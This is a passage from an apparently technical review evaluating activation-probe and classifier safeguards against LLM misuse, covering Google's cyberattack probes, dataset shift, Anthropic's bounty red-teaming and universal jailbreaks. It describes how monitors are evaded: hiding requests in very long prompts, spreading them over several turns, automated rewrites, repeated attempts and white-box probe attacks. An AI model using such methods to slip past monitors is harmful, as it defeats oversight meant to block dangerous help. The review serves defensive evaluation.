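Even the ordinary prompts came from different Google products, one for training and another for validation and testing. None of the validation prompts involved coding, but all of the test prompts did, so a probe that had learned to associate code with attacks would raise many false alarms in the test.

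To compare classifiers by a single number, Kramár and colleagues calculate a weighted average of the nine error rates:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The error rate on each set of attacks has a weight of 5, compared with 2 for each set of harmless security texts and 50 for each set of ordinary prompts. The weights add up to 129. A classifier that missed every long attack but made no other mistakes would have a weighted error of 5/129, or 3.9%. One that flagged every long ordinary prompt but made no other mistakes would have a weighted error of 38.8%. These weights suit a filter whose traffic is almost all harmless, but they can make a probe look acceptable when it fails completely on one kind of attack.

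The researchers used the same measure on the validation data to set each probe's threshold and to choose among its 100 training runs. Because the validation data had no long prompts, neither choice reflected performance on them. The attention probe chosen this way had a test error of 3.5%. The best of its 100 runs had an error of 1.8%, lower than that of any classifier in the main results, but the researchers could not have identified that run from the validation data. An operator who expects long prompts should therefore include some in the validation data, even if training on them takes too much compute.

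### Attacks inside very long prompts

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To build the long test prompts, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini name public code repositories related to a request, then filled most of the prompt with code from those repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

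The table gives the main results in percent. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments uses the maximum of ten-token rolling means with attention, described earlier. The row below it gives results for the same design, except that each head uses its highest single score.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
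|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 6.18 |
| EMA probe | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 38.14 |
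| Selected rolling-attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Rolling-attention probe, highest single scores | 1.7 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 2.21 |

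On short attacks, the mean linear probe and the attention probe did about as well as the other probes. On long attacks, the mean probe missed 99.1% and the attention probe missed 87.9%, because harmless code diluted the harmful passage. The attention probe was among the best on the 12 public datasets described earlier, where training and test examples come from the same source, so testing only on such data would have favored the wrong design.

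After Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks. The activations must therefore already have contained enough information to detect these attacks.

This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone, mainly because of the amount of data. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, a single layer produces 5,376 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a prompt of 900,000 tokens takes up 9.7 gigabytes, and a thousand such prompts would need almost 10 terabytes. The activations didn't fit into the memory of the training chips, so the researchers had to write software that loads them in batches.

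The EMA probe, a much simpler fix, missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts. MultiMax's false alarms also rose with length. Its 20-head version caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of long ordinary prompts. A higher threshold for long prompts might have reduced these false alarms, but the published error rates don't show how many attacks the probes would then have missed.

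The selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, although it was trained only on short texts. The AlphaEvolve probe did almost as well. Its weights were also trained on short texts, but long prompts had influenced its design, because the automated search that produced it used some of them to score candidates.

These percentages come from fewer than the 1,718 long attacks the paper lists for testing. The researchers removed most of the original set because those attacks shared requests with the training data. The results for nearly all classifiers are consistent with a set of 231 attacks. If the set had 231 attacks, the selected probe missed 7, prompted Flash 14 and the original attention probe 203. Chance could explain part of the gap between 7 and 14, but not the gap between 7 and 203. The attention probe trained on long prompts may have been tested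 on a slightly different set, because its 1.3% does not correspond to a whole number out of 231.

An answer is usually far shorter than a million tokens, so dilution matters less for a probe that scores only the answer. It could still matter when an AI agent produces a very long transcript. The score at each token should then depend mainly on recent text, and the operator should set the threshold using harmless transcripts of similar length.

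### Attacks spread over several messages

The multi-turn attacks start with innocent or ambiguous security questions and become openly malicious. Kramár and colleagues also generated conversations that develop in a similar way but stay harmless. A probe therefore can't separate the two groups by topic.

The new designs helped much less with multi-turn attacks than with long prompts. The selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate for short attacks. Even the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.3%. Prompted Flash missed 13.5%, possibly because it can process the whole conversation before it answers. A ten-token window is suited to detecting one suspicious passage, but some of the evidence in these conversations is in how the requests fit together. The activations of later tokens can include information about earlier messages, but 41 training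 examples may be too few for a probe to learn to use it.

The EMA probe flagged 94.6% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. The first rate is 1.25 times the second, so a flag from this probe multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.25, compared with 6.4 for the selected probe.

The false alarm rates are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, so they are imprecise. Each conversation accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so the attention probe's 3.3% corresponds to two false alarms and the selected probe's 11.5% to seven. The EMA probe flagged 46 of the 61, which is too many for the small sample to explain.

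### Did the probes beat the Gemini classifiers?

Kramár and colleagues also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same texts. In the main results of version 4 of their paper, Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and Pro 2.21%, both lower than the 2.50% and 2.64% of the rolling-attention probes in the table above. Only Flash Lite did worse than the best probes. These results contradict their statement that the rolling-attention probe with the highest single scores "outperforms all LLMs", and the similar claim in the caption of their first figure.

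The published errors also fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still beat every probe, but Pro would not.

The claim does hold in an appendix that uses the researchers' original weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and favoured probes with higher thresholds. There, two rolling-attention probes have errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers dropped this weighting because the probes missed too many attacks. The original attention probe matched Pro's 0.94% even though it missed 92% of long attacks.

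The appendix also allows a fairer comparison. With the higher threshold, the selected design flags short ordinary prompts about as often as Flash and Pro do, so the other errors can be compared directly:

| Error rate, in percent | Selected design, higher threshold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
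| Short harmless security prompts flagged | 2.0 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Harmless multi-turn security flagged | 1.6 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |

Flash missed fewer attacks than the probe in all three groups, but it flagged a far larger share of harmless security texts. The probe did about as well as Pro on short and long attacks but much worse on multi-turn ones. An operator with many cybersecurity customers might reasonably prefer the probe, while one who cares most about catching attacks would prefer Flash.

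A prompted model gives a yes-or-no answer, so an operator cannot adjust its threshold as easily as a probe's. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts, but none reduced both false alarms and misses. Their error bars are also wide enough that the ranking of the best classifiers could change. The results do support the paper's more cautious claim, made elsewhere, that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a small fraction of the cost. That is still a strong result for a probe that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, although multi-turn attacks remain a weakness.

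### Holding out whole datasets

The Gemini study tests shifts that its researchers chose in advance. Another approach is to train a probe on all but one of many existing datasets and test it on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from public datasets. The prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, as well as ordinary questions and emails. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the user's message.

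For comparison, Fomin used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The probe then trains on other prompts from every dataset in the test. The table compares the resulting AUROC values.

| Host model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset held out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
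| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, cross-validation suggests that the probe ranks a malicious prompt below a harmless one in 0.4% of pairs. When whole datasets are held out, it does so in 8.8% of pairs.

Detection differed even more between individual datasets, which the average does not show. When Fomin held each dataset out of training, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench at a threshold of 0.5, although both are collections of harmful requests. Reading the activation at a later token, just before the answer begins, raised detection on HarmBench to 65% but lowered it from 71% to 29% on llmail, a collection of prompt injections. No choice of layer and token worked best for every dataset.

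The false alarm rate also varied by dataset. The probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, but 17.4% of the emails from the Enron company archive. It flagged 6.8% of all the harmless prompts, and still flagged 3.7% at a threshold of 0.9. Both rates are far too high for a filter that blocks answers without a second check.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports an even larger drop. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on data from the same sources as the training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, in some cases to nearly zero.

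Such a low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the activations lack useful information, since guessing on a balanced test would give about 50%. Suppose a test set contains only harmful prompts, and a shift lowers their logits from about +2 to −1. At a threshold of zero, accuracy falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero. If harmless prompts of the same kind have logits around −5, a threshold of −3 would still separate the two groups. An operator who kept the old threshold would miss nearly every harmful prompt, but could use a few labelled examples to choose a new threshold without retraining the probe.

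AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it avoids this difficulty within a single test set. Fomin's overall figure only partly avoids it, because it pools scores from 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. Some of the 8-to-16-point gap may therefore come from differences in scale. The best threshold did vary widely from probe to probe, so an operator who faces new data would have the same problem.

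### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

*False Sense of Security* and Fomin both suggest that probes learn superficial patterns of their training data. Benchmarks make such patterns easy to learn. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

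For example, suppose that the harmful training prompts are role-play stories and that many of the harmless ones are emails. A probe might learn the logit

3 × (harmful intent) − 4 × (email format) − 1,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A harmful story gets +2 and a harmless email −5, so both are correct. A harmful email gets −2, or a 12% probability of misuse, and the probe misses it. A test with more stories and more harmless emails would never reveal the problem.

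Fomin tested whether activations contain enough information for such shortcuts. A linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy. This shows that the information is available, but not whether the misuse probe uses it.

To find out, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

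rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A feature with a weight of 0.80 that drops to 0.60 in the worst case has a retention of 75%. One that drops to 0.02 has a retention of 2.5%, so almost all its weight depended on a single dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched from evidence of harm to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse. With a cutoff of 50%, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe were shortcuts. Six of the 14 fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple check of the training data.

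The share of shortcuts varies from 14% to 56% as the cutoff varies between 30% and 70%. Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

A second experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The probe's accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, though it should have risen if the probe had used those directions only as shortcuts. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on llmail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents that use tools. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the directions that identify a dataset apparently also help to detect harm, which is plausible because a dataset of agent attacks differs from the others partly in the attacks themselves.

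Leaving a dataset out of training removes both its formatting quirks and its particular kinds of attack. A probe may then fail on that dataset because it relied on formatting quirks in its training data or because it has never encountered similar attacks. *False Sense of Security* infers that probes learn superficial patterns because they perform worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, but that difference alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

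General-purpose remedies did not help much. Fomin tried seven, including giving some examples more weight and training the classifier to ignore the source of a prompt. Their effects on held-out data ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. Replacing the linear probe on Llama with a small neural network lowered the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.841, perhaps because a more flexible classifier can fit more of the datasets' quirks.

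Changing the training data has worked better in some cases. For instance, Kale and Vishwanath added harmless counterparts of attacks, which make the surrounding conversation a less useful clue. The new examples have to break the specific correlation that the probe relies on, and the harmless scientific texts discussed by He and colleagues did not do this.

### Text classifiers on the same data

Separate classifiers also struggle with unfamiliar data. Fomin tested two small text classifiers, both built to detect prompt injections, on the same collection. One flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The other flagged 4.2% of them but detected only 8% of the injections hidden in outside data and none of the direct harmful requests.

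A prompted Llama 3.1 8B detected between 11% and 93% of the hidden injections, depending on the wording of its instructions. With the wording that led it to detect 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

LlamaGuard, a larger safety classifier, is a more useful comparison because it flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, close to the probe's 3.7% at a threshold of 0.9. LlamaGuard detected 97.4% of direct harmful requests, and the probe detected 64.7%. The probe detected more jailbreaks (59.5% against 28.9%) and more hidden injections (53.1% against 27.4%). LlamaGuard's developers trained it for direct harmful requests, so each classifier outperformed the other on the kind of text closest to its training. Fomin did not retrain LlamaGuard on the probe's data, so the comparison shows how existing tools perform, not which method generalises better.

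The Gemini results show a similar pattern for length. Prompted Flash Lite missed 55.4% of long attacks, far more than the selected probe. A full language model can therefore still miss many attacks in long prompts, even though it avoids the dilution that affects a probe's average.

### Does a larger host model help?

Some evidence suggests that probes generalise better on larger models. In Fomin's tests, the gap was about 16 points for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters and about 8 points for those with 8 and 27 billion. A larger model may represent harmful intent more uniformly, so that a direction learned from one dataset also works for another.

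The trend does not continue above 8 billion parameters. A partial test on Llama 3.3 70B gave a held-out AUROC of 0.910, about the same as the 0.912 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models are both Qwen models, so the difference could come from how their developer trained them. In *False Sense of Security*, accuracy fell sharply for models of every size tested.

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for high-stakes situations. Their best mean AUROC on texts from other sources was almost the same as the held-out result for Fomin's probe on the same host model, Llama 3.3 70B. McKenzie and colleagues' results seem to support the optimistic view, but the two studies used different tasks and different standards of comparison. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with language models that also had to judge unfamiliar texts, while Fomin compared each probe with its own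 near-perfect score on familiar data.

The partly retrained classifiers of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues are better evidence that the host model matters, because they outperformed small separate models only on unfamiliar prompts. A plain linear probe may benefit less from the host model.

Text may also be in a language absent from the probe's training data. The main results from Kramár and colleagues and from Fomin do not list errors by language, so a probe with good average results could still perform poorly in some languages. Anthropic's 2025 training data included translated prompts, which reduces the shift but does not test how a probe performs in a language it was not trained on. An operator can test this by translating the same harmful and harmless prompts and comparing their scores across languages. Encoded text is a related case. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues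 (2025), who found that probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher.

### When the model underneath changes

A new version of the model changes the activations that the probe reads, even when the text stays the same. If the new model has a different width, the old probe has the wrong number of weights and cannot run. Even if the width is the same, the coordinates may have different meanings.

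A probe trained on one model can fail on another. Suppose the old model gives harmful texts the two-dimensional activation (2, 0) and harmless ones (−2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives them logits of +2 and −2. If the new model rotates the activations by 90 degrees, they become (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the old probe gives both a logit of 0. The two groups are as far apart as before, and a new probe with w = (0, 1) would separate them perfectly.

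If the activations of two models differ only by a rotation, the distances between activations are the same in both. A probe that uses distances from reference examples, as in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, could then in principle carry over from one model to the other. Real models may differ in more complicated ways.

Fine-tuning usually starts from the existing weights, so it may change activations much less than replacing the model would. If it changes an activation from h to h + δ, the logit of a linear probe with weight vector w changes by w·δ. The operator only needs to set a new threshold if that change is about the same for all texts, but has to retrain the probe if it differs between harmful and harmless texts. To find out which is needed, the operator can run the old probe on the same stored texts before and after the update.

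Retraining a probe usually takes little compute. The new model has to process the training texts once, and Fomin reports that fitting each logistic regression took only minutes. Checking the new probe may take more work, because a good result on one model does not guarantee the same on another. When InjecAgent was held out of training, Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in that dataset. A probe trained the same way on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none of them, although both probes had near-perfect cross-validation scores. After replacing a model, an operator therefore has to retrain the probe and repeat the tests on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and held-out datasets.

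## Tests by human and automated attackers

The tests described so far used fixed texts, but people who want dangerous help from a model can keep rephrasing a request to find a version that works. An operator therefore also needs to know how well a probe resists adaptive attacks, which attackers develop against the specific defence being tested.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

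A fixed test measures the average miss rate over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a classifier misses 1% of attack strategies and someone tries 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the successful strategy also works on other questions, the attacker doesn't have to search again.

In Sharma and colleagues' automated test of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described earlier, only 4.4% of the jailbreaks succeeded. But when Anthropic paid members of the public to try to break the system, they found one universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many questions. This could not have been predicted from the 4.4% success rate, because that rate is an average over many attacks.

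### A monitor inside the model under attack

An attacker facing a separate classifier needs a single conversation that makes the guarded model give a usable harmful answer and makes the classifier score the exchange as harmless. A probe reads the guarded model's own activations, which the attacker's prompt has shaped, so a prompt that changes how the model processes a request might also change the probe's score.

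Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because they read a model's internal representations, which are much harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible because a model has to compute something about a dangerous procedure to explain it correctly, and an attack that prevented that computation would also ruin the answer. But Anthropic's summary includes no measurement that isolates the effect.

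Some attacks damage the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first attack and to 49% with the second. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first attack and about half with the second. The researchers expect that attackers can find methods that do less damage.

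The argument also has a gap, because the model may need information about the harmful procedure without necessarily needing it in the one direction that a linear probe reads. In a layer with 5,376 numbers per token, like those of Gemma 3 27B, the activations can change in 5,375 independent directions without changing the probe's logit. An attacker who can only type text has no direct control over the activations, so the geometry alone doesn't show how easy evasion is in practice.

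### Anthropic's paid red-teaming

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to attack four successive systems, an exercise known as red-teaming. Each participant received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find one strategy that worked on all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

Language models graded the answers against lists of key facts, as in the test on stored attacks. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. The paper defines a **high-risk vulnerability** as an attack that succeeds on at least six of the eight questions.

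The paper defines a **universal jailbreak** as a strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. An attack that gets answers to six of the eight questions would seem to qualify. But when the researchers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system, they use a stricter standard that requires success on all eight.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
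|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and their creators reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. No participant got all eight from either cascade. For the cascade without a probe, however, the paper describes the standard as detail "similar to" that of an unguarded model, rather than half as much.

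Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the cascade that includes a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four systems, based on its low vulnerability rate and the time the single successful attack took.

### How much one vulnerability can show

The measured rate is the lowest, but it is based on a single event. The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ) and of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ).

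The lower end of the interval is the λ at which the chance of seeing at least one event is 2.5%, which gives λ = 0.025. The upper end is the λ at which the chance of seeing at most one event is 2.5%, which gives λ = 5.57. Dividing both by 198 gives 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that overlaps the intervals of all the other systems.

If the production system had been as vulnerable as the oldest system, participants would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Allowing for uncertainty in the oldest system's rate raises that chance to 15%. If it had been as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, participants would have found 1.7 on average, with about a 50% chance of finding one or none. A system with a true rate of 0.005 would need to be tested with about 13 times as many queries to bring the upper end of the interval below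 that cascade's measured rate.

The three systems that judge the answer together with the prompt had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. Judging the two together, called exchange classification, therefore probably helped, but the counts don't show that adding a probe made the system harder to break.

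The intervals are too narrow because the events, like the stored attacks, aren't fully independent. The production campaign averaged 114 queries an hour, presumably with many near-repeats, and one discovery may lead to several related ones.

**Changes between campaigns.** For both cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions, with their grading lists, for practice. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Queries no longer used up credits. Practice material and higher rewards should make vulnerabilities easier to find, while free queries may encourage people to send more, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per query.

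The fairest comparison is therefore between the two cascades, which the researchers tested under the same revised rules, although the cascades guarded different models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that a similar difference between their first two systems mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That reasoning is less convincing for a probe, which is part of the guarded model. The cascade with a probe also refused slightly more production traffic (0.050% compared with 0.036%), and a stricter system should stop more attacks.

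The researchers counted only queries from users whose refusal rate exceeded 5%, to exclude people who used the programme for other purposes. This filter could bias the count by also excluding skilled attackers who rarely triggered the classifiers.

The successful attack on the production system took 30 hours, which the paper presents as the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average. The average discovery time for the cascade without a probe was 33 hours, slightly longer than the production system's 30. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues prefer the rate per query as the main measure because the others depend more on how much testing each system received.

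They also don't report which stage the one successful attack got past. It may have kept the probe's score too low for escalation, which is the concern about weak first stages, or it may have reached the external classifier and evaded it there. The result doesn't show which of the two is easier to evade.

### Attackers outside the bounty programme

According to a footnote in the same paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paid participants had found none in 569,000 queries, which shows that a campaign can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. The production campaign had about a third as many queries, so its lack of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence that none exist.

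Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the two governments' AI testing institutes direct access to classifier scores, which ordinary attackers don't see, so that testers could refine their attacks. A score provides much more information than a refusal. If a revised attack lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70 and the blocking threshold is 0.60, the tester learns that the change helped, while an ordinary user sees only another blocked answer.

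The UK's AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for one model as for another released six months earlier. A defence that experts eventually break can still be valuable, because many attackers have less skill and time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expresses this effort in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four hosted models and estimated the cost of finding an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found such an attack for Grok 4.5 and another for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at an estimated cost of under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would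 cost more than $14,000.

These estimates apply to a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI cautions that its result is not "a certificate of safety". An expert could find many more attacks on some models. The test also evaluates each model's training, filters and monitors together, so the results do not show how much a probe contributed.

Anthropic now also describes jailbreaks by severity and has published a draft scale in its *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework*. In September 2026, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. That finding isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts, for which attacks were graded by how many of eight questions they got the model to answer.

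### Google's automated attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on two sets of disguised prompts about cyberattacks. For the first, they applied publicly known jailbreaks to their short test attacks, which produced 17,108 prompts. Many of these share the same underlying request, so the set contains far fewer than 17,108 independent cases. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 431 attacks. The researchers checked that the guarded model's responses were harmful, so a rewrite that had lost its malicious purpose would not count as a successful attack.

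The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows how often each classifier flagged short ordinary prompts.

| Classifier | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected rolling-attention probe | 2.4 | 42.5 | 0.7 |
| Same design, higher threshold | 7.7 | 69.6 | 0.2 |
| Same design, highest single scores | 3.6 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
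| AlphaEvolve probe | 11.3 | 27.6 | 0.1 |
| EMA probe | 3.0 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean linear probe | 70.5 | 47.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6 | 33.9 | 0.2 |

The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on existing jailbreaks but worse on rewritten attacks. The probe missed 2.4% of the existing jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%. Of the 431 rewritten attacks, the probe missed 183 (42.5%) and Flash missed 89 (20.7%), a difference too large to attribute to the size of the test set. An operator who had tested only on existing jailbreaks would have chosen the probe, even though it missed about twice as many rewritten attacks.

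The probe's success on known jailbreaks also comes partly from its lower threshold. At the higher threshold, it flagged ordinary prompts about as rarely as Flash did, but its lead over Flash on known jailbreaks shrank to one percentage point, and it missed 69.6% of the rewritten attacks. The comparison is still not entirely equal, because Flash raised many more false alarms on harmless security questions.

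Some probes did better on the rewritten attacks. A version of the selected design that uses the highest single scores missed 23.0% of them, close to Flash's rate. The EMA probe missed only 14.2%, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn security conversations.

Kramár and colleagues call the second set "adaptive red teaming". The published miss rates are consistent with a total of 431 prompts for every classifier, so the comparison is closer to a fixed test than to a bounty programme in which attackers respond to each system's decisions.

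The researchers first tried a more adaptive method. An attacking model had up to ten turns per request and received feedback after each one on whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. On 100 requests with 20 runs each, this worked no better than making the first attempt ten times independently. A human expert might learn much more from the same feedback, so it could still be useful to attackers.

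Attackers can be very effective just by repeating an attempt, and a miss rate per attempt doesn't show this. If 5 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, chance of at least one success. An operator can respond by reviewing all of a user's requests together, because someone who makes ten attempts may trigger several flags before succeeding. Kramár and colleagues accordingly present their work as a supplement to user-level safeguards, and write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

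### What an ordinary user can't do

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) summarises research showing that attackers with access to a model's internals can evade probes, as can models fine-tuned to do so. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested an attacker with full access to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and to a single-layer probe that detects prompt injections. At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, the attack reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%, while the model kept following the injected instructions.

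The same attack hardly affected a separate text classifier, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. This gives some support for combining a probe with an external classifier, but the attacker targeted only the probe and could have tried to fool both. The test was also small. The published rates are all consistent with a set of 40 prompts, in which case the text classifier's decline amounts to one prompt.

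An ordinary user of a hosted model can't read the model's weights or activations, doesn't have the probe's weights, and normally doesn't see the probe's scores. The user also can't retrain the model to keep those scores low unless the operator sells fine-tuning. The developer could unintentionally train the model to evade the probe by rewarding low probe scores during training. None of these barriers exist for a model with public weights, and anyone who runs it can leave the probe out.

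A user of a hosted model can still write any prompt, see whether the system blocks the answer, and try again until the operator intervenes. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme worked under roughly these conditions, but they also had practice questions and grading lists.

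## Reports from deployed systems

Test sets and hired attackers can show where a probe fails, but measuring how often it would interrupt ordinary users requires live traffic. Anthropic has published figures from one month of live traffic. Google DeepMind says it runs probes in Gemini, but its paper gives no error rates from live use. Launch announcements and press reports add some details for later models.

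### A month of shadow deployment

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic but its decisions don't affect the answers users get. The researchers counted how many answers the system would have refused.

The production cascade's 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate come from this test. The system would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

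Anthropic describes the same test as "one month of deployment" and gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, 0.05% is the refusal rate on all queries, which includes correct refusals, so it is close to an upper limit on the false alarm rate. For example, if half of the 500 queries refused per million were real misuse, only 250 per million would be wrongly refused.

The figure doesn't measure how much misuse the system misses. To estimate that, reviewers would have to read exchanges that the system let through, and they would have to read many because misuse is so rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the system misses 10% of those, reviewers who picked exchanges at random would find one miss per 100,000 exchanges on average.

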